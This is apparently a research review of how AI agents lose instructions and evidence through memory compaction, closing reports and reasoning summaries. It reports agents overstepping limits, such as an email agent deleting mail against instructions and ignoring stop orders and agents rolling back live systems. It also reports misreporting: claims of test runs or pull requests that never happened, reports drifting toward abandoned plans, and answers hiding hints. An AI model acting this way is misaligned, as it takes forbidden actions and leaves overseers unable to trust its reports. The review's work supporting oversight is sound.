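The instruction to stop mattered much more than the condition attached to it. In a related test with new notes, restoring only the stop label cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while restoring only the condition left them at 73.4%. For the shop's backups, this suggests that every rewrite needs to keep the words "do not delete", because a reminder that Priya hasn't yet done her check may not be enough.

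### One explanation or two?

At first sight these results point in opposite directions, since findings gain force and prohibitions lose it.

| Study | What the models passed on | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Belem and colleagues | Scientific and radiology sentences | More certain |
| *The Broken Telephone Changes Tone* | News articles | Fewer hedges, more factive markers |
| *Lost Before Translation* | Health claims at ten levels of certainty | Towards the middle from both ends |
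| Sun and colleagues | Restrictions on an agent's actions | Less binding |

Both effects could have the same cause if models tend to drop qualifications, such as hedges on claims and conditions on permissions.

There is good evidence that qualifications are easily lost. In the news experiment in *Lost Before Translation*, hedges had a half-life of one hop, while the name of the city survived all 100 hops in every chain. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compares summaries of 100 medical articles. The odds of an overly general conclusion were almost five times as high in models' summaries as in those by human experts.

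Lost qualifications can also change decisions. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models judge companies' prospects from 300 quarterly filings and then from summaries of them. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. The summaries changed the verdict in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7.0% when a model reread the filing. Putting the missing context back restored the original verdict in 37% of the changed cases, while adding the same number of other omitted facts restored it in 16% to 19%.

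But dropped words can't fully explain these changes. Certainty rose even when the length stayed the same, and in Sun and colleagues' example the note still mentioned the missing approval.

Another possibility is that models pull everything towards a moderate tone. *Lost Before Translation* tested this with ten texts about artificial sweeteners, which ranged from very tentative to absolute. Their assertiveness scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 out of 10, and after 100 hops all ten were near 4.4. The same effect that makes tentative claims sound more certain may therefore weaken a firm warning such as "must not".

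This explanation is attractive, but the sweetener texts made claims and gave no instructions, so the experiment didn't measure how binding an instruction sounded. The explanation also fits poorly with Belem and colleagues' finding that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite raised the certainty of about 20% of scientific sentences that were already confident. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support, because it found that AI-generated text uses "should" and "have to" less often than human writing. But it covers newly written text, and a model that seldom chooses such words may still copy them faithfully.

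Prohibitions also face a pressure that hedges usually don't, because they can keep an agent from finishing its task. Most of Sun and colleagues' handoffs added a reason to carry on, such as a deadline or a precedent. Zeng's strong relay only had to reissue each brief, and it lost very few of the facts, which included forbidden actions. This suggests that prohibitions don't fade merely because a model copies them, though it doesn't show that they kept their full force.

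The evidence therefore fits two overlapping causes better than one. Models drop or reword qualifications of every kind, and pressure to finish a task weakens prohibitions further. None of these studies put a hedged finding and a prohibition in the same message and measured how each changed. An experiment that did so could vary the length limit and the deadline separately. If the deadline weakened the prohibition but not the hedge, that would indicate two causes.

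Until someone runs that test, developers shouldn't assume that one remedy will fix both problems. An instruction to preserve certainty reduced the bias in scientific sentences, but Belem and colleagues didn't test it on orders. Restoring the stop label protected the restrictions in Sun and colleagues' tasks, but it would not preserve the engineer's doubt about the test machine.

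## Summaries an agent writes for its own memory

An agent on a long job writes notes to itself. Its record of commands, file contents and test results can outgrow the model's context window within hours. The harness then replaces the older part of the record with a summary, a step called compaction, and the agent continues from there. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 decisions that harness builders make in code and rarely write down, including what compaction must preserve.

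Compaction need not damage the log, because the harness can store the full transcript while giving the model only the summary. But overseers' instructions can still be lost from the agent's context, and the agent's later reports about its earlier work are based on the summary instead of the full transcript.

### From full history to summary

Harnesses differ in the details, but the sequence is usually this:

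1. After each turn, the harness counts the tokens in the context. It starts compaction when ℓ(H) ≥ αL, where ℓ(H) is the length of the history, L is the model's limit and α is a chosen fraction.
2. It sends the history to a model, usually the agent's own, with a prompt asking for a summary.
3. It removes the history from the model's view, apart from any parts it keeps word for word.
4. The next request contains the developer's standing instructions, the summary and a line telling the agent to continue.
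5. When the context fills up again, the model summarises a history that begins with the previous summary.

According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), α is usually between 0.90 and 0.95. Anthropic's developer page *Compaction* describes a service that writes the summary automatically when the input passes a threshold. AWS's *Compaction* gives a default threshold of 150,000 tokens. It also warns that a custom summarising prompt replaces the default, so a developer who writes one to protect a particular rule loses all the default instructions.

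Prompts for these summaries differ in how much they cover rules. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two. Anthropic's prompt calls for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", and doesn't mention the user's restrictions. The other, from a harness component called Pi, has fixed headings, including "Constraints & Preferences".

Harnesses also differ in what they keep word for word. Some keep the latest turns or the files the agent is working on. Others keep each old tool call but replace its output with a placeholder. The user's first message is often not kept word for word, so a rule in it is lost unless the summary repeats it, and summaries have little room to do so. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, the history was on average 182 times as long as the text that replaced it. At that ratio, 100,000 tokens would shrink to about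 550.

UK AISI's *Compaction*, part of the documentation for its testing software, describes an option in which the model provider replaces the conversation with a compressed version in its own format. An overseer who wants to know what information the agent still had may then have no plain text to check.

Suppose the developer in the refund example had added "don't disable any tests without asking me", and the harness compacted the history after action 5. The summary might read "Rounding rule changed. 41 of 42 tests pass. Next: get the last one passing." This is accurate but leaves out the developer's instruction. If the agent then disables the test, someone reading the full log would see the instruction and the violation, and could easily conclude that the agent had defied the developer, even though it could no longer see the instruction.

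If the harness compacted the history after action 8 instead, the agent would write its closing report from the summary. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) found that after compaction an agent can't tell which entries came from the environment and which the summarising model inferred, so it treats both as facts. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent was following a specific entry in the summary when it took the action that caused the failure. These were task failures, not false reports, but a closing report based on the same summary would contain the same errors.

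### The email agent that lost an instruction

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, described giving OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, access to her email (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process.

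Screenshots show the agent running commands to delete every email from before 15 February that wasn't on its list to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

Yue's statement is the main evidence for the cause. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to her, and the screenshots show the agent's commands but not the summary it was working from. A lost instruction would explain why the agent started deleting but not why it continued, because her orders to stop were new. The harness may not have delivered those orders until the agent had finished its turn, or the model may have received them and ignored them.

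Wang and colleagues built a controlled version of the case. They gave an agent based on gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest which to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with the Pi prompt that OpenClaw uses. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but never approved a deletion. The researchers continued each of 20 compacted sessions five separate times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Keep going", which gave 100 sessions.

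The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary kept the constraint in only 25 sessions, even though the prompt had a heading for constraints. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions shared only 20 summaries.

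Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool.

*Governance Decay* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that models can follow instructions less reliably in long contexts even when the instructions are still there. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, which suggests that length alone was not the main cause here. But the agent was also further into the job after compaction, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the missing rule from the effect of being later in the job.

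### Compaction with and without the rule

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, isolated it by changing only the rule. In simulated workplaces, five models carried out ordinary jobs such as recovering a database or preparing a purchase. Each job had a permitted way to finish. Partway through, a tool appeared that would let the agent do something the operator had forbidden.

In ten kinds of job, the models took a forbidden action in 62% of 250 runs when their summaries omitted the restrictions, and in none of 250 runs when they could see the original instructions. The researchers then compared three versions of the context in four of these jobs, with 100 runs of each version.

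| What the agent could see | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|
| The full history | 0% |
| A summary that kept the restrictions | 0% |
| A summary that omitted them | 87% |

One job was to prepare the rollback of a faulty software release without carrying it out. If a preliminary check failed, the agent had to wait for the release owner. The shorter summary mentioned the goal, the failed check and the fact that "a direct rollback target is available", but left out the restriction. The agent rolled back the live system. When the summary included the restriction, the same model asked the owner for permission.

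The researchers left the restrictions out on purpose, so the 87% measures what can happen after a loss, not how often losses occur. The four jobs were also among those with the highest violation rates. Across all ten jobs, the violation rate ranged from 30% to 92% depending on the model. In a separate test with six other jobs, models that could see the restrictions still broke them in 9% of the runs where a forbidden action was possible. Where no such action was possible, they broke none, with or without the restrictions.

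The agents' status messages gave no sign that a rule was missing. In the ten jobs with restrictions omitted, 62% of runs had a violation, but the messages contradicted the true state of the system in only 4.4%. Most of the agents reported a forbidden action accurately, as an ordinary step. An overseer who checks only whether such a report is true will miss the violation, so overseers also need to compare the report with the original instructions.

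### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

Estimates of how often compaction removes a rule vary widely. Wang and colleagues built a set of tests, CONPACT, in which summaries kept an average of 17% of users' constraints. Salle and colleagues found that about 81% remained after compaction in real coding sessions.

| | CONPACT | Real coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 15 constraints, each inserted into 150 long histories | 269 that users gave in 44 sessions |
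| Content | How the model should behave | Also what it should build |
| Place in the history | First message, in the main test | Wherever the user gave them |
| Summaries | Mostly by open-weight models, some by simple cutting | By the models users had chosen in Claude Code |
| Counts as kept if the summary | States the constraint | States or clearly implies it |
| Kept | 17% | About 81% |

The instructions that Salle and colleagues counted included feature requirements, such as "show a warning if the file is missing", as well as rules of conduct. Feature requirements made up 36% of the instructions, and compaction lost only 6.2% of them. It lost 35.9% of process instructions, such as "pause for review between phases", and 36.8% of exclusions, such as "don't touch this file", both about six times the rate for features. The researchers suggest that an agent can recover a feature requirement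 from the code it has written, whereas an instruction about how to work may exist only in the conversation.

However, the mix of instructions explains little of the gap. About 74% of the instructions other than feature requirements survived, and even among exclusions, 63% did.

The constraint's position probably explains more. When Wang and colleagues put the constraint at the start of a long tool-using history, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept it in 36% of cases, compared with 57% when it was in the middle and 80% when it was at the end. Retention also fell as this kind of history got longer, from about 90% at 10,000 tokens. Labelling a constraint as important or repeating it helped, but the benefit of repetition levelled off at around 30 mentions.

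The researchers made many of CONPACT's histories by joining separate conversations, so a rule such as "use metric, not imperial" may have nothing to do with what follows. A summarising model could reasonably treat such a rule as no longer in force. But in a further test of 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, no method kept more than 28.6%. This suggests that the choice of summarising model accounts for much of the gap.

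Nobody has run the same summariser on both sets of material, so the causes are hard to separate. The 81% average is more realistic for someone using a strong coding agent today. The CONPACT result is a better warning for someone who uses a cheap summariser and gives a rule only once, at the start of a long job, which is roughly what Yue did. The loss of more than a third of exclusions matters more than either average to an overseer worried about forbidden actions.

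### Repeated compaction

Salle and colleagues also measured losses over many rounds of summarising. Agents had to rebuild existing programs and were told not to copy the original, use the internet or base their work on the original's code. These three rules appeared only in the first message, so agents could not recover a rule from their context once a summary had dropped it. The summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary was missing an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

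The average summary dropped 2.73 rules for GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The GPT models also compacted their histories far more often, so they wrote a larger share of the later summaries. Some of the increase over time may therefore come from the changing mix of models rather than from repeated summarizing.

Task scores did little to reveal these losses. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. Developers who tune compaction by scores alone could therefore erase their own rules without noticing. Losing the rules did not start the cheating in these runs, though, because the cheating began before the first compaction. The researchers suggest that the cheating may instead have led the models to drop the rules, since a model that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in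 a summary.

In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly summarize the instruction files that developers write for their agents. The model used the prompt from Claude Code's compaction command and had to halve the text in each round. It preserved 53% of the safety rules after one round and 10% after five.

Repetition may not be the main reason for that fall either. If each round halves the previous output, about 3% of the text remains after five rounds. When the same model shortened the text in one step, it kept 39% of the rules at a quarter of the original length and 24% at a tenth. Keeping 10% of the rules after five rounds fits that trend, so much of the loss could come from how short the text had become.

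The study also shows how a score can hide missing rules. The researchers' own system copies rules unchanged, checks that they are all present, and issues a warning if they don't fit. When the researchers removed the check, the system reported perfect recall on files crowded with rules and procedures, but dropped an average of 57% of the rules without warning.

The researchers' usual score also overstated retention, because it was based on key words. People who graded a sample judged that 28% of the rules the score had counted as preserved were weaker than the originals, often because a qualifier was missing. Under human grading, the preserved share fell from 64% to 41% for a simple method that keeps only the beginning of a text, and from 91% to 86% for the researchers' system.

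### Losing what the agent hasn't worked out yet

A user's rule is explicit, so the summarising model could copy it. But an agent also gathers observations whose meaning isn't clear yet, and a summary can discard those without anyone knowing that they mattered. Liu measured this kind of loss in game-playing chains of eight successive agents, each of which inherited a 300-character note.

All six models learned less in a chain than a single agent that kept its whole history. After eight games, five of the six chains had reached roughly the level that a single agent reached after three or four games, and the sixth did slightly worse. Liu changed one condition at a time, so the loss can be separated into parts. The scores below, out of 5, are for gpt-6.1-sol on the ten games where its loss was largest.

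| What each new agent received | Score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new, because one agent played throughout | 4.24 | |
| The full record of earlier games | 4.29 | +0.05 |
| A note written from the full record | 3.47 | −0.82 |
| A note written from the last note and one game | 1.65 | −1.82 |

Across all the games, the notes carried conclusions forward well. If one of gpt-6.1-sol's notes had a fact right, the next note also had it right 89% of the time. But the next note supplied a missing fact only 14% of the time, and it repeated 60% of false statements. When a model could solve a game within two attempts, the chain lost almost nothing. The loss grew when a rule took several attempts to discover, because each agent threw away clues that made sense only in combination.

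An agent at the online shop might see one refund come out a cent short on Monday and another on Thursday, both in Swiss francs. If Monday's summary reads "one rounding error, fixed", which leaves out the currency, no later agent can connect the two errors. An overseer who reads only the summaries can't either, though anyone with the full log still could.

### Protecting rules and evidence

When Wang and colleagues changed Anthropic's prompt to also ask the summarising model to keep every rule, retention improved, but it reached at most 37.6% on long chats.

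Storing lasting instructions outside the summary worked better. A small model read each user message as it arrived and added any instruction that would still apply several turns later to a separate list, which the harness attached to the summary. Because the summariser never rewrites this list, later rounds of summarising can't degrade it. The list captured 90% to 95% of the constraints in the three CONPACT settings, where ordinary summaries had averaged between 1% and 12%. Compliance on two-option questions rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

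The method reads only users' messages, so it would miss a restriction that the agent found in a company document. The published procedure adds rules and skips duplicates but describes no way to remove a rule that the user has withdrawn.

Pinning is the general term for keeping rules word for word while shortening everything else. Zerhoudi and colleagues' system pins both rules and procedures, and it kept all the rules when it halved the text once. It kept 96% of them over five rounds of shortening, though this is hard to reconcile with the 80% it kept when it cut the text to a tenth of its length in one step.

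A system can pin only the rules it recognises, and many aren't phrased as orders. Given statements such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin", gpt-5.4-mini identified 62% as safety rules. When asked instead whether removing the statement could make some action unsafe, it identified 90%. For rules already in a file, Joshi recommends the simpler method of reloading them from the source after every summary.

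Pinning protects only evidence that someone has recognised as important. Recovering anything else requires the full history, and how much that helps depends on who reads it. Rereading it helped Liu's note-writers, but when Salle and colleagues saved it to a file and told the agent where to find it, no model's score clearly improved. On one benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They measured only task scores, not whether agents used the file to recover lost rules.

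An agent may not open such a file because it doesn't know what it has forgotten. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) therefore recommends telling the agent what compaction removed and labelling statements in the summary as earlier claims, not verified facts. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* also compares each summary entry with evidence from the original history and deletes unsupported entries.

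None of these methods guarantees obedience, since the agent still made deletions in 13 sessions after a reminder. The delete tool in that experiment required no approval. If the harness had required the user's approval for each deletion, the agent could not have deleted anything without it, whatever its summary contained.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes having a model compare each summary with the list of pinned rules at the moment of compaction. If any rules are missing, the harness blocks or repairs the summary. The harness also records which rules each round kept or dropped, along with a link to the full transcript and a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes to it. An investigator could then tell whether an agent had broken a rule it could see or one that compaction had already removed.

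## What users are shown: closing reports and reasoning summaries

A developer who gives a coding agent a task usually comes back to its closing report. Many products also offer a short version of the reasoning the model wrote while working. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites interviews in which developers said they oversee agents with spot checks instead of full review. For many runs, the report and the reasoning summary may be all anyone reads.

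### How much a closing report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared closing reports with logs from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls, and about 83% of the sessions ran in Claude Code. A model split each report into single claims. Software then matched any claim that named a file or command to the first log entry containing that name, and a model tried to place the rest. The omission rate is

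omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to) / (all logged actions)

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a usable report and a log, mean omission was 0.906, so the average report mentioned about one action in eleven. In the median session, it was closer to one in twenty.

This is less serious than it sounds, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, and nobody would read it. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a report with four claims can cover at most 6.8% (4/59) of a 59-action log, however well the agent chooses them. The typical report came fairly close to the limit set by its length.

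The measure also gives every action equal weight. Suppose the agent in the refund example reports, "I fixed the refund rounding, ran the tests and added a note to the list of changes." That covers three of the ten actions, for an omission of 0.7, much better than average. A report with only "I disabled the partial-refund test" would score worse, at 0.9, even though it includes the one thing the shop needs to know.

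The researchers also measured how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. They gave a model the report and asked it to list the actions it implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. They compared the list with the log using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of listed actions that were right with the share of real actions that were listed. The mean was 0.202 and the median was 0.143.

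Length limits this score too. If a list has four entries, all correct, and the log has 59, F1 is 2 × 4/(4 + 59) = 0.127. The reader also recovers only the types of action, and knowing that the agent edited three files doesn't reveal that one of the edits disabled a test.

Omission was only 1.6 percentage points more common in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Reports on good and bad runs look much the same, so an overseer can't reliably pick out the bad runs by looking for short or vague reports.

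### Claims without a matching action

About a third of the claims described outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed". A log is often a poor check on these, because it records what the agent did and not whether it worked. But some claims had no action behind them at all. These are examples that a person judged unsupported:

| Claim in the report | What the log contained |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Searches through test files, but no test run |
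| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File edits and a status check, but no push |
| "Created PR #117." | Commands inspecting an automated build, but none that created a pull request |

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the agents may have believed they had reached the state they described. The developer could also have done some of these things outside the logged session. Either way, a reader who saw only the report would think somebody had run the tests.

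The study tried to measure how often this happens but couldn't. The model that matched claims to actions also judged whether the log supported each claim, and it rejected 35.3% of them. The researchers then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 67% of these claims, while the human coder accepted 36%. They disagreed on 44 claims, and the model was more lenient on 37 of those. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.185.

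The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the 35.3%, though they think it is more likely too low than too high. The hand count can't replace it, because they stratified the sample by the model's verdicts and included only claims that the simple matching rules couldn't place. The omission figures still hold, since a lenient matcher can only make reports look more complete.

### Drift towards the plan

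Agents often announce a plan before they start, so the study could compare three records of the same session: the plan P, the log L and the report R. The researchers turned each record into a sequence of the six action types. They then compared pairs of sequences using the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of steps that appears in both in the same order, even if other steps come between them.

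divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

|P| is the number of steps in the plan, and |R| is the number of steps in the report. Divergence is the share of the plan that the agent didn't carry out in order. Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but stops after the edit. It has completed two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. If it then reports, "I edited the file and ran the tests", both reported steps are in the plan but only one of the two is in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

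In the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, mean divergence was 0.36. Reports didn't generally favour the plan, and median repair was exactly zero, but repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Reports were usually closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, but tended to describe something more like the abandoned plan when agents departed furthest from it. So reports may be least reliable when agents improvise, which is when overseers would most want to know what happened.

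I would not lean on the size of that correlation, some of which may be built into the measures.

Both measures use the same log, so a log that lacks the planned steps raises divergence and can also raise repair. Controlling for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed the relationship, but the median report has four claims, so the repair score can take only a few values. The six types are also so coarse that, in the refund run, disabling the test and making the legitimate fix both count as writing, and neither measure would register that the test was disabled.

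The study doesn't establish why reports drift. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mention training that favours coherent stories and a habit of anchoring on the plan. Compaction could also contribute if a summary keeps the plan but drops the details of what the agent did. None of these explanations requires an intention to mislead.

### Descriptions of submitted code

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which pairs the new code with a description for reviewers. When an agent writes the description, it is a closing report that reviewers can compare with the code.

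*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents. The study's software scored each description on whether its length suited the amount of code, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. The software flagged 406 requests, or 1.7%, as clear mismatches. In a sample of 600 that people had labelled, 74% of its flags were right, but it found only 55% of the real mismatches. If those rates held for the whole collection, about 2.4% of the requests would be real mismatches.

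Even that would miss subtler faults. If a description of the refund fix read "Fix rounding, update tests", it would pass, because the agent did change a test file.

People then classified 432 descriptions that were partly or clearly wrong. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes that weren't in the code. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained generic or placeholder text. Some of the claimed changes may be unfinished work, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent writes a description at the start and never updates it, reviewers see the agent's plan rather than a report of its work.

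Reviewers accepted most of the badly described changes that came from agents other than GitHub Copilot. Across all five agents, they accepted 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the others. The low rate for flagged requests is largely due to Copilot, which accounted for 234 of the 406. Reviewers accepted only 3.4% of its flagged requests. For the other four agents combined, the paper's figures imply that reviewers accepted about 62% of flagged requests and 82% of the rest.

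Two other studies are more favourable to agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were consistently close in meaning to their code. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents were better than people at describing individual commits, the small saved steps that make up a pull request, but worse at summarizing the whole request.

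These results don't rule out a small share of false descriptions, because similarity scores are poor at finding them. An embedding model that Gong and colleagues tried flagged 60% of all requests, and only 8% of its flags in the labelled sample were correct. The weakness on whole requests matters more for oversight, because a closing report has to cover a whole run.

### When an agent reports to another agent

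A mistake or gap in a subagent's closing report can pass straight into the report that the coordinating agent writes for the user.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that injected faults into messages between agents over 29,000 runs. Of the resulting failures, 21% gave no immediate signal. Agents in a flat arrangement still completed 53% of their tasks when messages were faulty, because the evidence could reach the other agents by another path. Agents in chains and hierarchies, where messages had no alternative path, completed about 3%. Most tools that send out subagents and collect their replies are hierarchies.

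The final answer can also be wrong when the agents' replies are correct. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identified 1,702 transcripts in which the agents' coordination caused or worsened a failure. In 219 of them, the final step chose or assembled the wrong answer even though the agents had supplied usable signals. In 348, the supervisor failed to ask the right follow-up questions or insist on checks.

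Neither study measures how much of a subagent's work its reply covers, so neither provides a figure comparable to one action in eleven. If both reports in a two-level system left out nine tenths of what they were meant to cover, the user would learn very little about the subagent's conduct.

### Four levels of access to reasoning

In the logs that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 11.5% of the sessions had a reasoning entry, and the median length of these entries was 40 characters. The researchers suspect that these entries were summaries.

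*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of access to a model's reasoning. Each step away from the computation can lose or distort information.

| Level | What the reader gets | What can go wrong on the way to it |
|---|---|---|
| I. Internal computation | The model's activations and the causal paths through them | |
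| II. Raw reasoning | The text the model writes before it answers | It can leave out factors that shaped the answer, or justify the answer after the fact |
| III. Processed reasoning | A summary or filtered version of that text | It can lose hedges, backtracking and self-corrections, and gain false coherence or unsupported claims |
| IV. User-facing explanation | The final explanation in an interface or report | The writer may favour clarity, company policy or persuasion over accuracy |

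Suppose the refund agent's raw reasoning reads, "The failure might come from my change. Or the test is out of date. I'm not sure, but skipping it gets the suite passing." A summary might read, "Determined that the test was out of date and updated the suite." In the closing report, the agent might then state only that the tests pass. The summary, at level III, omits the agent's doubt, and the closing report, at level IV, also omits its decision to change the test suite.

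The gap between levels I and II may be growing. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought. The model can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. A perfect copy of its reasoning would therefore show an overseer less than a perfect copy of an older model's reasoning would.

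Access to more material doesn't guarantee better judgement. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade security analyses by the open-weight model DeepSeek-14B. The jury saw the code, the raw reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer. It matched the human label in 42% of cases, while calling every analysis correct would have matched in 53%. Across analyses by three models, it identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones. A human expert with the same materials agreed moderately well with the original human labels, so the materials were more useful to a person than to the jury.

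### What providers show

The largest American providers don't show ordinary customers the raw reasoning of their hosted models, but open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers, generally expose it.

| Models | What the customer can see |
|---|---|
| Claude 5 and later | No reasoning text by default, a summary on request |
| Gemini | A summary, if the developer switches it on |
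| OpenAI's hosted models | A summary, in some cases missing |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek R1 | The raw text |

According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current developer documentation, no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. A separate model summarizes the reasoning, and the model the customer is using never sees the summary. Some Claude models may refuse if a user asks them to put their internal reasoning in the answer.

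The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software sends back so that the model can continue. A company can therefore store its refund agent's full reasoning without being able to read it, and an investigator would need Anthropic's help to do so.

When Anthropic first introduced visible thinking, it showed the raw text, arguing that this would help people understand and check Claude's answers. It later changed this policy. According to its October 2025 documentation, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned the full text, but the Claude 4 models returned summaries, and customers could ask for full access in rare cases.

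Google's *Gemini thinking* describes Gemini's summaries as versions of the model's "raw thoughts". OpenAI's clearest statement is from the time of its o3 and o4-mini models, when *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explained that users saw only summaries of the reasoning. Vercel, which sells access to many companies' models, documents a summary option on its page for GPT-6 Astra.

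Sometimes even the summary is missing. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* described missing summaries as expected behaviour for o3 under some conditions, particularly when a request included tools. Agents depend on tools, so this affected the runs where an overseer would have most use for a summary. Google's *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese version of its guide, tells developers to allow for reasoning blocks with no summary, so an empty summary field in a log doesn't mean that the model didn't reason.

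Providers have reasons to withhold the reasoning text. Davies and Bearman note that competitors could train their own models on it, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out. It can also be wrong or offensive. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that OpenAI put no direct training pressure on these models' reasoning, partly because such pressure can teach a model to hide misbehaviour. It warns developers not to show users the unrestricted text without filtering, moderating or summarizing it.

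That advice makes more sense for a shop's customers than for its auditors. Davies and Bearman propose giving qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, access to raw reasoning. AI developers set a precedent in early 2026 when they shared raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, during a pilot risk assessment.

### The gap between reasoning and answer

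Information can disappear between a model's reasoning and its answer even when nobody summarizes anything. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or an answer supposedly taken from a stolen answer key. Young then searched the model's reasoning and visible answer for words related to the hint in the 10,506 cases where the model chose the wrong answer that the hint recommended.

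| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The 55.4% is a share of all cases. When the reasoning mentioned the hint, the answer left it out 63% of the time. Across models, the reasoning-only share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

Many of the answers were a single letter, which leaves out the hint along with everything else, so much of this is less sinister than it sounds. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash correctly identified A as the answer in its reasoning, noted that the supposed answer key gave C, chose C, and answered only "C". A model that has to explain its answer might mention the key more often.

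Other cases are harder to excuse. DeepSeek-R1 followed a hint to a wrong answer about diabetes and invented a medical explanation that appeared nowhere in its reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its reasoning that it would leave a point out of the answer "to avoid confusion".

The percentages are approximate because the word search misses paraphrases, and some of the search words, such as "source" and "consistent", could easily appear by chance in reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. A model might also have reached some of the wrong answers without the hint. But these problems can't easily explain why reasoning-only cases outnumber answer-only cases 121 to 1.

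A model asked afterwards to explain its answer may leave out reasoning text that affected the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted artificial hints directly into the reasoning of three models, which processed the hints as if they had written them. Across 45,000 samples, the hints reliably changed the answers, but the models systematically failed to acknowledge this influence when asked about it.

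### Loss in the provider's summary

In Young's experiment, one model wrote both the reasoning and the answer. With a provider's reasoning summary, a second model writes the summary from the first model's reasoning. The summary might omit the hint, as the answer did, or include it and give readers a warning that the answer lacks. Young didn't test which happens, since the study covered no proprietary models and no providers' summaries.

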